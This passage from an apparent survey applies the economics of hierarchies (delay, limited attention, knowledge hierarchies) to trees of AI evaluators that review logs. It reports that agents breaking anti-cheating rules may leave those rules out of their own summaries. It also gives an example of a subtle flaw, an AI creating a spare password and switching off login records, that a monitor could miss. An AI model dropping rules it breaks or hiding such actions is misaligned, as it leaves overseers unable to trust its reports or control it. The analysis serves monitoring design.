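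| Levels | Shops | Value when b = 0.5 | Value when b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 91.2 | 430.7 |
| 2 | 100 | 9.2 | 206.1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 98.6 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 47.2 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 22.6 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | under 0.01 | 10.8 |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | under 0.01 | 5.2 |

In the faster environment, the root is not worth its cost even at 100 shops, although the bound is 768. In the slower one, it is worth its cost up to a million shops, and the bound is about 900 million. An organisation that has grown too large in this sense should abolish its head office and make its divisions independent. Van Zandt adds that allowing the divisions to trade with each other would lower the limit further, because they would need a head office less.

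The 2004 version of the paper reaches the same conclusion, that delay and administrative cost together limit size. Both versions treat the number of offices on each level as a continuous quantity, as Keren and Levhari did. In a companion paper, Van Zandt (2004) derives bounds on the errors this approximation causes.

Van Zandt's model fits the evidence less well on the shape of the best hierarchy. In the model, the hierarchies with the highest profit per shop have narrower spans towards the base, because small offices near the shops can act on fresh information. Spans in businesses tend to widen towards the base, as Keren and Levhari predicted.

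The model also predicts that organisations become smaller and delegate more when their environment changes faster, and become larger and more centralised when managers work faster. Information technology may have both effects, since it speeds up a firm's managers but also its competitors, which makes the firm's environment change faster. Van Zandt and Radner cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that linked information technology to smaller firms. This would fit the theory if competitors' speed mattered more, but so would a link to larger firms if managers' speed mattered more, so the evidence is a weak test of the theory.

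### How many people should watch a changing market

A firm can also have too many staff for a task of fixed size. *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty* (Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt, 2001) models a firm that has to track one changing quantity, such as the state of its market, from imprecise observations. More observations give a more accurate estimate of what the quantity was when the firm collected them, but they take longer to combine.

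In the simplest version, the firm takes n observations every k periods and uses only the latest set. Its staff can add pairs of numbers in parallel, and each addition takes one period. The average cost per period is

e/n + (⌈log₂ n⌉ + (k − 1)/2)v + (n − 1)w/k.

Here e is the variance of the error in one observation, v is the variance of the change in the market per period, and w is the wage for one addition. The three terms are the cost of imprecision, the cost of using old information and the wage bill. The table gives the cheapest choices when e is 1 and, for paid staff, w is 0.001:

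| Change per period, v | Observations, free staff | Observations, paid staff | Periods between sets, paid staff | Additions per period, paid staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 7.0 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 32 | 3 | 10.3 |
| 0.001 | 512 | 126 | 16 | 7.8 |
| 0.0001 | 8,192 | 256 | 71 | 3.6 |

If staff are free, the firm should take a new set of observations every period, and the calmer the market, the more observations it should use. If staff cost money, the firm does the most work per period when the market changes at an intermediate rate. In a very volatile market, combined information is out of date before anyone can use it, so the firm should act on the latest single observation. In a very calm market, the firm still takes large sets of observations, but so rarely that a small staff can handle them.

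Meagher and colleagues found the same pattern when the firm also used earlier observations, and when a fixed hierarchy of salaried managers did the work. They proved that the best hierarchy has one manager at both extremes. They conjectured the rise and fall in between from numerical tests, and the rise is not perfectly smooth.

This result concerns the number of people working on one question, not the number of units an organisation covers. In Van Zandt's hierarchies, a calmer environment always raises the bound on size, because extra offices come with extra shops to coordinate. A calm environment is therefore a reason for an organisation to cover more units, but not to assign more people to each question.

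In all these models, a subtotal leaves out nothing its reader needs, so the only flaw in a report from below is that it is out of date. This assumption is reasonable for sales figures that someone will add up anyway, but less reasonable for a manager who reads ten long reports and has room to mention only a few of the problems in them.

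## Limited attention and details lost in summaries

If a superior can absorb only a limited amount of information, reports must be shorter than the material they cover, and even a diligent superior has to decide without some of the facts. This limit differs from delay because a manager with limited attention cannot learn everything that matters, whereas in Radner's model one manager with enough time could do everyone's work.

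### Managers with limited study time

Geanakoplos and Milgrom (1988), in *A Theory of Hierarchies Based on Limited Managerial Attention*, modeled managers who share a goal but must choose what to find out. As in Van Zandt's model of resource allocation, the managers divide a budget level by level among shops with uncertain needs. But they receive no reports from below, so they must study the units under them directly. Managers estimate a unit's needs more accurately the abler they are and the longer they study it.

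Van Zandt describes a simple case in which each shop's loss is the square of the difference between what it gets and what it needs. The total loss is smallest when every shop gets what it needs plus an equal share of any surplus. Suppose three shops need 10, 20 and 30, and the manager has 66 to divide. A manager who knows each shop's need gives them 12, 22 and 32, for a total loss of 12. If the manager knows only that the average need is 20, each shop gets 22 and the total loss is 212.

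Hiring more managers makes more information available for these decisions. Garicano and Prat report that the best number of managers falls as their wage rises and grows with the value of information. As managers' ability increases, the best number first rises and then falls, because managers who learn very little are not worth their wages and a few very able ones can achieve all possible savings.

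Limited attention does not by itself limit the firm's size. Van Zandt explains that two firms can always gain by merging if the top manager of one becomes a subordinate in the other. Suppose a manager has given a shop 20 and learns that it needs only 10, so its loss would be 100. She also supervises a newly acquired shop, which has 20 and, as far as she knows, needs about 20. If she moves 5 to the new shop, the first shop's loss falls to 25 and the new shop's expected loss rises by 25. The merger saves 50 without anyone having studied the new shop.

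In a balanced hierarchy, the result depends on whether managers can get accurate totals. Suppose each manager can read three numbers, and someone outside the hierarchy supplies the total need of every division. The root reads three totals and divides the budget perfectly among three divisions, whose managers do the same. Van Zandt shows that r managers can then serve 2r + 1 shops without error. If the needs have variance σ² and each manager costs w, the net gain per shop is

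(1 − 1/n)(σ² − w/2).

If managers are worth hiring at all, this rises with the number of shops, n, and the firm has no optimal size.

Suppose managers can look only at individual shops. In a firm with two divisions of 500 shops each, the root manager needs to know how the divisions' total needs differ, but can look at only three shops. If the shops' needs are independent, this removes 0.3% of the variance in that difference. Geanakoplos and Milgrom showed that a balanced firm of this kind has an optimal size. A larger firm should split up because its root manager knows too little to divide resources usefully.

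Van Zandt argues that assuming ready-made totals is too optimistic and assuming only raw data is too restrictive, since real hierarchies can summarise data as it moves up. Whether limited attention restricts a hierarchy's size therefore depends on how good those summaries are.

### Grouping units that affect each other

An organisation can also reduce what its top managers need to know. In *A Partial Theory of the Optimal Organization of a Bureaucracy*, Crémer (1980) asked how to group units into divisions. In his model, as Garicano and Prat describe it, the firm fixes transfers between divisions in advance, but each division can rearrange resources internally once it sees what its units need. The best grouping minimises the variance of transfers between divisions, making them as predictable as possible.

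Suppose that each week workshop A needs either 10 more parts than usual or 10 fewer, and workshop B needs the opposite. Workshops C and D offset each other in the same way, independently of A and B. If A and B form one division and C and D another, neither division ever needs extra parts from outside. If A is grouped with C and B with D, then in half of all weeks one division will be 20 parts short and the other will have 20 too many. Someone above them would then have to find out which division was short and which had the surplus. Units cannot always be grouped well, because some depend on many others.

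Keren and Levhari added imperfect summaries to their model of delay in *Decentralization, aggregation, control loss and costs in a hierarchical model* (1989). Combining observations as they move up the hierarchy saves superiors time but introduces error into their decisions, so the best hierarchy balances time against error. These errors occur even without slacking or misreporting, so they count as honest errors here. The model also allows superiors to delegate decisions, but this causes what Keren and Levhari call "control loss".

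### What a summary cannot restore

The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits what anyone can do with a summary. Let F be the fact that matters, such as whether a log contains a flaw. Let X be the log, Y a report on it, and Z a second report written from Y alone. Then

I(F; Z) ≤ I(F; Y) ≤ I(F; X),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In plain words, no later step can restore what a summary dropped, however intelligent the reader. The condition that Z depends only on Y is important, because a reader who can go back to the log escapes the limit.

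The theorem allows for summaries that lose nothing important. If the root only needs to know whether any of 1,000 pieces contains an obvious flaw, a yes or no from each evaluator is enough at every level. If it needs to know which piece, each report must also include a number identifying it. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, add that a summariser who does not know the question in advance has to divide limited space among everything a reader might ask about.

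Reports of limited length must leave out some problems when there are many. Suppose each report has room for five problems and each superior reads ten reports. The root then sees at most 50 problems, however large the tree. If a million pieces of the log contain 10,000 problems, at least 9,950 never reach the root. This may not matter if evaluators can rank problems by seriousness, because the five worst problems in the log will be in the top five of every report that covers them.

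Ranking fails when a problem looks minor on its own. One piece of the log might show the AI system creating a spare password, and a distant piece might show it switching off the record of logins. Each evaluator could reasonably leave its observation out of a short report, and then nobody would see the two together. Crémer's principle suggests giving related pieces to the same evaluator, but this requires knowing beforehand which ones are related.

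### The chance that a flaw reaches the root

Suppose a base evaluator notices a flaw, and each report on the way up keeps it with probability p, independently of the others. With H levels above the base, the flaw has to survive H reports, so it reaches the root with probability p^H.

| Chance that each report keeps the flaw | 3 levels | 6 levels | 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 99% | 98% |
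| 0.99 | 97% | 94% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 74% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 53% | 12% |

Six levels with a span of 10 and 20 levels with a span of 2 both cover about a million pieces. The wider tree has fewer levels, so it is better if superiors summarise ten reports as carefully as two. If they are less careful with ten, it is still better as long as the probability that each report still mentions the flaw is above about 0.967.

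This is the same arithmetic as in Williamson's model, where a constant fraction survives each level, so there is again a finite best size. But if each level loses only 1%, the firm in the earlier example, with a span of 5, is most profitable with 46 levels, which would require far more workers than any organisation could have. Small losses in honest reports therefore limit size in principle, but they wouldn't constrain any hierarchy that someone might build.

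The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to pass on. Suppose instead that 98% of flaws appear in every report, while the other 2% are subtle and each report has only an even chance of mentioning them. The average chance that the first report mentions a flaw is still 0.99. After 20 levels, about 98% of all flaws reach the root, compared with 82% under the original assumption, but only 1.6% of the subtle ones survive six levels. The constant-loss formula can therefore underestimate how many flaws get through overall while greatly overestimating how many subtle ones do, and those are the flaws an evaluator tree is most needed for.

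### Facts passed from model to model

Experiments with language models support this objection to a constant rate of loss. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article containing 26 facts and other details. They told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, and repeated this for 100 steps. In 100 runs, an average of 8.8 details survived to the end, and almost all the loss came in the first 20 steps. If losses had continued at the early rate of about 5% per step, almost no details would have survived.

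Some details survived better than others. The name of the city always survived to the end, while half of the hedges and claims disappeared after one step. A warning such as "this change may be unsafe" resembles a hedge more than a place name, so it might disappear early. But the models were relaying news and were not told to preserve warnings.

Each model in these chains read only one message, whereas reports in a tree must share limited space. In a related experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara passed on four arguments about housing policy, either separately or in one text. An environmental argument that people tend to find weak kept 34% of its content when passed on alone and 14% when combined with the others. Human readers recalled fewer facts from relayed texts but found the texts more credible, which suggests that the final reader may not notice that anything is missing.

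AI agents also summarise their own work. When an agent's history becomes too long for the model to read, the software running the agent replaces the history with a summary and continues from there. Developers call this compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make it less accurate.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how many rules went missing from models' summaries during long programming tasks. Three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet, appeared only once in the instructions. The prompt for each summary asked the model to keep constraints that should persist, but the first summary still omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Models differed greatly, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51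 rules per summary on average and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

Some of this loss may not be honest forgetting. Salle and colleagues point out that cheating started before the first summary, and that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it. In 44 real coding sessions they also examined, a single summary dropped 19% of users' instructions overall. It dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that models keep what they need to continue the task, which may not include all the information needed to do it correctly.

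A single summary can lose a lot of detail. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), models summarized an agent's history to a tenth of its length. The agent then completed 46% to 69% of the tasks it had reliably solved before, depending on which model wrote the summary. A tree with a span of 10 compresses by the same factor at each level if all its reports are equally long. But an agent continuing a task probably needs more detail than an evaluator looking for serious flaws, so these figures are not estimates of p.

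### Splitting and merging long texts

Experiments on summarising long documents resemble an evaluator tree more closely. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI trained a language model to summarise whole books by summarising short sections and then summarising the summaries until one remained. Later researchers used the same method with models that had not been specially trained for it. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested it on court documents and novels with Llama 3.1 models, splitting each text into pieces of 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They warn that repeated merging can amplify false statements as well as omit true ones. They scored only the finished summaries, not each level separately.

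Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the sources of loss. They write the fraction of the ideal score that a system achieves as a product:

ρ = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model.

- ρ_task is what would remain if every worker reported perfectly and the best possible manager merged the reports. It is low when the answer depends on connections between pieces.
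- ρ_agg measures what the actual manager loses in merging perfect reports.
- ρ_model measures what the workers' own errors cost.

The results depend heavily on the instructions given to the workers. Suppose the task is to find the second-smallest number, and the two pieces contain 3, 8, 9 and 4, 5, 7. If each worker reports the second-smallest number in its piece, the manager receives 8 and 5 and cannot recover the right answer, 4. The manager can find it if each worker reports its two smallest numbers instead. Xu and colleagues improved the results by using another model to plan such instructions.

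They then compared splitting the text with having one model read all of it, using 2024 models and texts of 128,000 tokens. Splitting made little difference to looking up a stored value. It often helped with finding numbers, answering questions and summarising, because a single model became less accurate as the text grew longer. It did worse than a single model at identifying an anonymous character in a script, where the clues were spread across many scenes.

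Xu and colleagues also prove that splitting must eventually outperform a single reader if the single reader's loss grows faster than linearly with length while the loss per piece stays bounded. But they define loss as −log ρ, so a loss that grows linearly with length means that ρ shrinks by a constant factor with each added piece. The theorem establishes that a split system can deteriorate more slowly than a single reader, but not that it stays accurate however large it gets.

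### Remedies and the attention they cost

One remedy is to have two evaluators write every report independently. If each omits a flaw 1% of the time, both omit it only once in 10,000 cases, and 99.8% of flaws are still reported after 20 levels. But each superior now reads twice as many reports, and there are twice as many superiors, so the reading above the base quadruples. The gain depends on the two evaluators making different mistakes. If both would make half of the omissions, about 90% of flaws are still reported after 20 levels.

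Another remedy is to let evaluators send urgent warnings straight to the root. This resembles what Garicano and Prat call management by exception, in which people work independently until one of them sees something abnormal and calls a meeting. The organisation has to decide which signals justify a meeting. In a tree with a million base evaluators, a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 sends the root about 1,000 false warnings. If the root can read only 50, a genuine warning has about a 5% chance of being among them. To keep the number of false warnings constant, the false alarm rate must fall tenfold each time the tree grows tenfold.

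Reports can also include original text. Ou and Lapata attached passages from the source to the summaries at each level. The method that most often scored best combined summaries with key sentences extracted from the source, but the passages were about as long as the summaries, so the model had roughly twice as much to read. *ConCise* (2026) describes a system that adds new notes to a list and never rewrites old ones. This prevents details from being lost through repeated rewriting, but the list grows with every round of work.

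Finally, superiors can go back to the raw data. Colaco and Lahjouji had a small language model read a document containing 12 facts, then asked it for each one. When the model repeatedly summarised its notes, it recalled 33% to 56% of the facts. When it could search an archive of the original text, it recalled about 95%.

Salle and colleagues found no such benefit when they saved an agent's full history to a file and told the agent where to find the file. Task scores stayed about the same for two models and fell for a third. The results may differ because the questions in Colaco and Lahjouji's test indicated what to look up, while an agent working from a summary has to realise that something is missing.

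Summaries can also lead a search to the wrong place. *Semantic Compression Trees* (2026) describes a system that searches research papers through a tree of summaries, where the top level has only one or two sentences per paper. In one test, the system chose the wrong paper for about four in five questions, and searching further down the tree could not correct the mistake.

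## Passing hard problems up to scarcer experts

A superior who reads a report on everything soon runs out of attention. An organisation can save some of that attention by letting people at the base do the work they can and pass up only the problems they can't solve. Garicano and Hubbard (2016), in *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, give the example of radiology, where residents read routine X-rays and ask a senior radiologist about the difficult ones. The senior radiologist's knowledge could serve any number of patients, but she has to look at each difficult X-ray herself, so her time limits how many she can help.

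In a knowledge hierarchy, members solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to fewer, more specialised experts. Luis Garicano worked out the theory in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Everyone in his model wants the same thing and works honestly, so perfect monitoring would change nothing.

### Garicano's model

Each person on the lowest level, the floor, meets one problem per period, and a solved problem is worth 1. The problems lie on a line from the most common to the rarest. Nobody can tell how hard a problem is without trying it, so people cannot send it straight to the right expert. A floor worker who fails asks someone in the first layer of experts, who either gives the answer or passes the question to the next layer. Three numbers describe the work:

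- c is the learning cost, the cost to one person of learning one more unit of the line.
- h is the helping cost, the share of an expert's time taken by one question, whether or not the expert can answer it.
- λ is the predictability of the problems. Someone who knows the first z units of the line fails on a share e^(−λz) of problems. If λ is 1, the first unit covers 63% of problems and the first two cover 86%. If λ is 2, the first unit alone covers 86%.

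Members specialise because knowledge of rare problems would go mostly unused if everyone acquired it. If a certain problem turns up once in 1,000 cases and 1,000 floor workers all learn to solve it, each of them uses the skill once in 1,000 periods on average. If one expert learns it and the others ask, only one person has to be trained, and that person uses the skill about once every period. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a survey of the field, quotes the economist Harold Demsetz on this point: "Direction substitutes for education."

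Floor workers should learn the common problems because their questions take up experts' time. Suppose that problems of type A make up 60% of cases and type B 30%, and both take equally long to learn. If floor workers learn A and experts learn B, floor workers ask about 40% of cases. If floor workers learn B and experts learn A, they ask about 70%. The organisation solves 90% of cases either way, but the second arrangement needs nearly twice as much of the experts' time.

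Each layer is smaller than the one below because it sees only what that layer could not solve.

### The solution

Let z₀ be the range a floor worker learns and z the range an expert learns. Experts in every layer learn ranges of the same length, because the problems left over after each layer follow the same pattern as the original ones. Let w be the organisation's net output per person, which is also the value of one period of anyone's time, and let K be the full cost of having the experts deal with one question.

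A floor worker applies knowledge to one problem per period, and an expert applies it to 1/h questions. At the best choice, a little more learning costs exactly as much as it saves in questions to the next layer:

c = λe^(−λz₀)K for a floor worker, and c = λe^(−λz)K/h for an expert.

Together these give e^(λz) = e^(λz₀)/h. The right-hand side is also the span, because each floor worker asks e^(−λz₀) questions per period and one expert can take 1/h. So s = e^(λz), which means that

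z = ln(s)/λ and z₀ = ln(s)/λ + ln(h)/λ.

Since h is less than 1, ln(h) is negative, so the floor's range is shorter than an expert's by −ln(h)/λ. Experts learn more because they use their knowledge more often.

The span follows from adding up the costs. The value of a problem has to cover the floor worker's time, learning and expected need for help, so 1 = w + cz₀ + e^(−λz₀)K. A question costs K = h(w + cz) + e^(−λz)K, since an expert who cannot answer it has to ask in turn. The two earlier conditions make the last terms equal to c/λ and hc/λ, and they make K equal to hcs/λ. Eliminating w leaves

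s = λ/c − ln h.

Suppose that λ is 1, c is 0.1 and h is 0.2. Then the span is 10 + 1.61, or about 11.6. An expert learns a range of 2.45 and a floor worker a range of 0.84. With 1,000 floor workers, the hierarchy looks like this:

| Layer | People | Problems reaching it per period | Problems it solves | Share of all problems still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1,000 | 1,000 | 569 | 43% |
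| First experts | 86 | 431 | 394 | 3.7% |
| Second experts | 7.4 | 37 | 34 | 0.32% |
| Third experts | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.03% |

Net output per person in the hierarchy is 0.82. If everyone worked alone, each person would learn a range of 2.3, solve 90% of problems and produce a net 0.67. The hierarchy therefore raises output per person by 22%, even though about one member in 12 does no production work. Little work reaches the top, because fewer than one problem in 25 gets past the first layer of experts. In a tree that adds up sales figures, by contrast, every figure has to be counted in the total that reaches the root.

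Lower learning costs and quicker help both widen the span, but floor workers solve more problems themselves in the first case and fewer in the second. Halving the learning cost raises the span to 21.6, and floor workers then solve 77% of problems instead of 57%. Halving the time it takes to help with a problem raises the span only to 12.3, and floor workers then solve 19%, because it becomes worthwhile to ask about most problems. Either change might have contributed to the flattening of large American companies, which Keren and Levhari's model of delay could not explain.

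### Where a limit could come from

This solution doesn't limit the size of the organisation. With twice as many floor workers, the hierarchy needs twice as many experts in each layer and produces twice as much. The number of layers is also unlimited, because adding a layer always solves some of the remaining problems and takes a proportionally small number of people. With 1,000 floor workers, the fourth layer of experts would need about a twentieth of a person.

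Depth is limited if each layer needs at least one whole person. In the example, the third layer has work for only 0.64 of a person, but it is still worth filling because the expert solves 2.9 problems per period, and the expert's time and learning are worth only about 1.06. An expert in a fourth layer would receive 0.28 problems per period, worth far less than the 0.82 the same person would produce elsewhere. If everyone's range stays the same, a third layer is worth adding once the floor has about 360 people, a fourth at about 4,200 and a fifth at about 49,000. Each added layer needs a floor nearly 12 times as large, so the limit on depth rises with the logarithm of size.

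Depth is also limited if experts have to know everything that the people below them know. A consultant, for example, usually has to train as an ordinary doctor first. The table shows the highest net output per person for two sets of costs, with λ equal to 1:

| Expert layers | c = 0.1, h = 0.2, own range only | c = 0.1, h = 0.2, everything below too | c = 0.3, h = 0.5, own range only | c = 0.3, h = 0.5, everything below too |
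|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| 1 | 0.805 | 0.798 | 0.461 | 0.418 |
| 2 | 0.815 | 0.806 | 0.483 | 0.417 |

When learning and help are expensive, overlapping knowledge makes even a second layer of experts unprofitable. When they are cheap, a second layer still adds 1%, and a third layer adds less than 0.1%. A strict limit exists in that case too, but it comes many layers later, at problems so rare that they hardly matter.

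Both limits restrict the number of layers but not total size, since an organisation with the best number of layers can still add people to each. The whole-person requirement even gives large organisations an advantage. *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) describes a version of the theory, from a 2012 paper by Caliendo and Rossi-Hansberg, in which every firm has exactly one full-time person at the top. With a fixed number of layers, average cost first falls as the firm grows and then rises, because the top person can serve more people only if those people learn more and ask less. Adding a layer brings average cost down again, and the lowest achievable average cost falls with each added layer.

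An example shows the size of the effect. Suppose again that λ is 1 and h is 0.2, that everyone earns a basic wage of 1, and that each unit of knowledge adds 0.1 to a person's wage. The cheapest firm with each number of expert layers is then:

| Expert layers | Floor workers | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.361 |
| 1 | 15 | 1.211 |
| 2 | 207 | 1.201 |
| 3 | about 2,800 | 1.200 |

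A firm with 100 floor workers and one expert would pay 1.315 per solved problem, and a second layer would cut this to 1.203. Average cost therefore never rises permanently, so scarce expertise does not stop a firm from growing. In the 2012 theory, only demand for the firm's product does. After the first two layers, however, scarce expertise gives the firm very little reason to grow. Growing from 207 to 2,800 floor workers saves less than a tenth of a percent, and any other problem that worsens even slightly with size, such as delay or lost detail, could outweigh that saving.

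Expertise could limit an organisation's size directly if the people at the top were irreplaceable. If only one person in the world could solve the hardest problems, an organisation that doubled its shop-floor workforce could not hire a second, and that person's time would cap the number of such problems it could solve.

### Recognising a problem one cannot solve

In Garicano's model, people always know when they have failed, so a floor worker either solves a problem or realises that it needs an expert. Real people sometimes give a wrong answer and believe it is right.

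Suppose that in the example above, each person mistakes 5% of the problems beyond their knowledge for problems they have solved. The floor cannot solve 43% of problems, so it gives wrong answers to about 2.2% of all problems. The experts' mistakes add less than 0.2%, bringing the total to about 2.3%. If nobody made these mistakes, three layers of experts would leave only 0.03% of problems unsolved. Adding more layers cannot reduce the floor's 2.2%, because those problems never reach an expert.

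The organisation could also have experts review the floor workers' answers. If experts review every answer and each review takes as long as answering a question, each expert can serve only five floor workers instead of 11.6. Total spending on experts' wages then more than doubles, while accuracy rises by about two percentage points. That might be worthwhile for a hospital but not for a call centre.

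People can also make the opposite mistake of asking for help they don't need. If floor workers ask about a tenth of the problems they could have solved, experts receive 13% more questions. Both mistakes can be honest, but employees may also have reasons to hide a failure or hand off tedious work.

An evaluator tree relies on the same kind of recognition. An evaluator at the base can ask a more capable model to look at a piece of the log that it finds suspicious but hard to judge, but it will not ask about a piece that it wrongly considers harmless. The flaws that most need an expert are the subtle ones, which a base evaluator is also least likely to recognise as difficult.

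Another simplification is that experts are always free when someone needs them. Alan Beggs dropped this assumption in *Queues and Hierarchies* (2001), where jobs arrive at random and may wait for a worker with the right skills. By standard queueing formulas, if questions arrive at random and take varying times to answer, a question for an expert who is busy 90% of the time waits on average nine times as long as the average answer takes. If two such experts share one queue that receives twice as many questions, the average wait falls to about 4.3 times. Queues therefore give large organisations another advantage. Waits are longest for small groups of busy experts, which make up the upper layers of a knowledge hierarchy.

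### Evidence from law offices

Garicano and Hubbard estimated the gains from a knowledge hierarchy in American law offices, where partners hand routine work to associates, the lawyers they employ. Their data come from the 1992 Census of Services and cover 9,283 offices. In their model, a partner with n associates has (n + 1)^θ units of productive time, all of it as valuable as the partner's own work on the problems. If θ were 1, helping the associates would take no time. The lower θ is, the more time goes into coordination.

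They inferred θ from partners' hiring decisions. A partner should hire associates until the last one brings in only as much as they cost. If associates cost little compared with average revenue per lawyer and partners still do not hire more, the returns to extra associates must fall quickly. They estimated θ at 0.71, which means that a first associate adds 64% as much productive time as the partner has alone, and a partner with three associates has the productive time of 2.7 lawyers instead of four. Estimates by field ranged from about 0.50 for lawyers who represent plaintiffs in negligence cases to about 0.87 for corporate law specialists.

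Revenue averaged $227,000 per lawyer. Garicano and Hubbard calculated that it would have been at most $175,000 if partners and associates in each office had divided the problems at random, with no help from one another. The hierarchy therefore raised output by at least 30%. If help had taken no time, revenue would have been about $280,000 per lawyer, so the offices achieved about half of the possible gain.

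These estimates assume the theory's structure is correct. The census did not measure lawyers' knowledge, and the researchers also had to estimate what partners earned. The hierarchies were small, with an average of 0.6 associates per partner, so the study provides little evidence about tall ones. It does show that helping takes time, and that this time grows quickly enough to keep spans narrow in this industry.

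*Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2018) finds that coordination costs fell steadily between 1977 and 1992. As a result, hiring a first associate extended a partner's skill by about 30% more at the end of that period than at the start. Caliendo and colleagues also cite Garicano and Hubbard's finding that offices in larger markets have more associates per partner, as one would expect if experts need enough hard cases to stay busy.

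### Evidence from French firms

The theory predicts that wages rise at every level when a firm grows without adding a layer, because everyone has to learn more. If the firm instead grows by adding a layer at the top, the new expert handles the rarest problems, so everyone below can know less and wages in the existing layers should fall. In the example with one full-time person at the top, a second expert layer becomes worthwhile at about 30 floor workers. The share of problems those workers can solve then drops from 83% to 58%, and their wage drops by 8%.

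Caliendo and colleagues tested this on French manufacturing firms from 2002 to 2007, using data covering about 90% of the sector's value added. They sorted employees into four layers by occupation: owners and directors, senior staff, supervisors, and a bottom layer of clerks and manual workers. Firms with one layer averaged about €200,000 a year in value added, and those with four averaged about €8.9 million. Most firms that changed their structure added or dropped a single layer.

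Firms that added a layer cut average pay in their existing layers by 12.2% relative to the general trend, and firms that dropped one raised it by 12.2%. Firms that grew without adding a layer raised pay at every level. The pattern held for each layer separately. When firms added a layer, wages fell across the whole distribution, so the drop was not just the result of moving well-paid people into the new layer. Firms lowered average pay by changing whom they employed, mostly by hiring people with less experience, and rarely cut anyone's wage.

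This is good evidence for the theory, since a simpler account, in which growing firms hire more and better people, would predict that pay rises in both cases. But wages are an indirect measure of knowledge, and the study was not designed to show that adding a layer causes the change. Some results also fit the theory badly. Only 56.5% of firms with four layers had fewer hours of work in each layer than in the one below. When firms added a layer, hours usually grew proportionally more in the lower layers, while the theory predicts more growth in the higher ones. And because the occupational categories allow at most four layers, the data cannot show whether firms stop adding layers at some depth.

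There are few other tests, as Bouziri and Diaye (2014) noted when they tested two of the model's predictions on French data. *Testing Models of Hierarchy* compares several theories with the personnel records of one large European high-tech manufacturer from 1997 to 2004. The records show who reported to whom, which is rare in such data. Some of the results fit the knowledge hierarchy, but it did not account for all of them.

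A laboratory experiment by Klockmann, von Schenk and von Siemens (2021) tested whether groups find the best arrangement when they are free to choose it. Members decided what to learn and whether to work or stand ready to help. When production needed rare as well as common knowledge, the best arrangement was for one member to become a manager, learn the rare part and help the others. Most groups eventually found the efficient division of labour, but some settled on an inefficient one. Organisations may therefore fall short of the theoretical gains even when nobody has a reason to shirk, because each member's best choice of what to learn depends on what the others have learned.

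### AI as worker or expert

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to a two-layer knowledge hierarchy. A person's knowledge is the share of problems that he or she can solve, and a more knowledgeable person can solve every problem that a less knowledgeable one can. An expert can serve 1/(h(1 − k)) workers who can each solve a share k of problems. AI agents can be workers or experts, all of them have the same knowledge, and computing power is plentiful compared with human time.

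The effect on people depends on how much the AI knows. If it is only as knowledgeable as a human worker, it takes over routine work and the best human experts switch to helping it. Some former workers become experts, and the remaining human workers get help from less knowledgeable people than before. If the AI is as knowledgeable as a human expert, it helps the least knowledgeable workers, and some former experts return to routine work.

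Better AI workers need help less often, so each human expert can serve more of them. In two of the cases that Ide and Talamàs plot, both with a helping cost of 0.5, an expert can serve 3.5 AI workers if each solves 42.5% of problems, and 13.3 if each solves 85%. But some experts' spans narrow when AI is at the level of a human worker, because the experts who used to help the best workers now help AI agents that know less.

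No firm in this model uses AI in both layers, because an AI expert can solve only the same problems as an AI worker, so its help is worthless. This assumes that a problem is either within an AI's knowledge or beyond it. An identical copy might succeed where the first one failed if it had more time, better tools or better luck, which matters for evaluator trees that use the same AI model on every level. In an extension of the theory, different AI models can coexist, but only if the weaker ones need much less computing power, since otherwise everyone uses the best one.

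Later work suggests that AI could also eliminate a knowledge hierarchy. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models a firm that automates part of its workers' tasks. As automation spreads, the best level of knowledge for the remaining workers rises or stays the same. Under some conditions, the span of control first narrows and then widens. Under others, the firm does best when workers learn everything, so it needs no experts.

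*The Turing Valley* (2024) drops the assumption that one party's knowledge contains the other's. Suppose an AI can solve 50 problems out of 100 and a human can solve the same 50 and 10 more. The human can then solve only 20% of the problems the AI passes on, compared with 60% of fresh ones. Helping the AI is a good use of the human's time only if answering a question takes less than a third as long as working on a fresh problem.

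Now suppose the human can still solve 60 problems out of 100, but 40 of those are among the 50 that the AI can't solve. The human can solve 80% of the problems the AI passes on, compared with 60% of fresh ones, so the passed-on problems are a better use of the human's time even if they take just as long. Here the hierarchy's gain comes from its members knowing different things, and the human would be worth asking even if the AI could solve more problems overall.

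## The cost of coordinating specialised work

In a knowledge hierarchy, problems are independent, so one worker's solution never has to fit another's, but in much work it does. Dessein and Santos (2006), in *Adaptive Organizations*, cite Kodak, where separate groups designed the parts of a camera at the same time. The groups changed their parts, often for the better, without telling each other, and the finished parts usually did not fit together.

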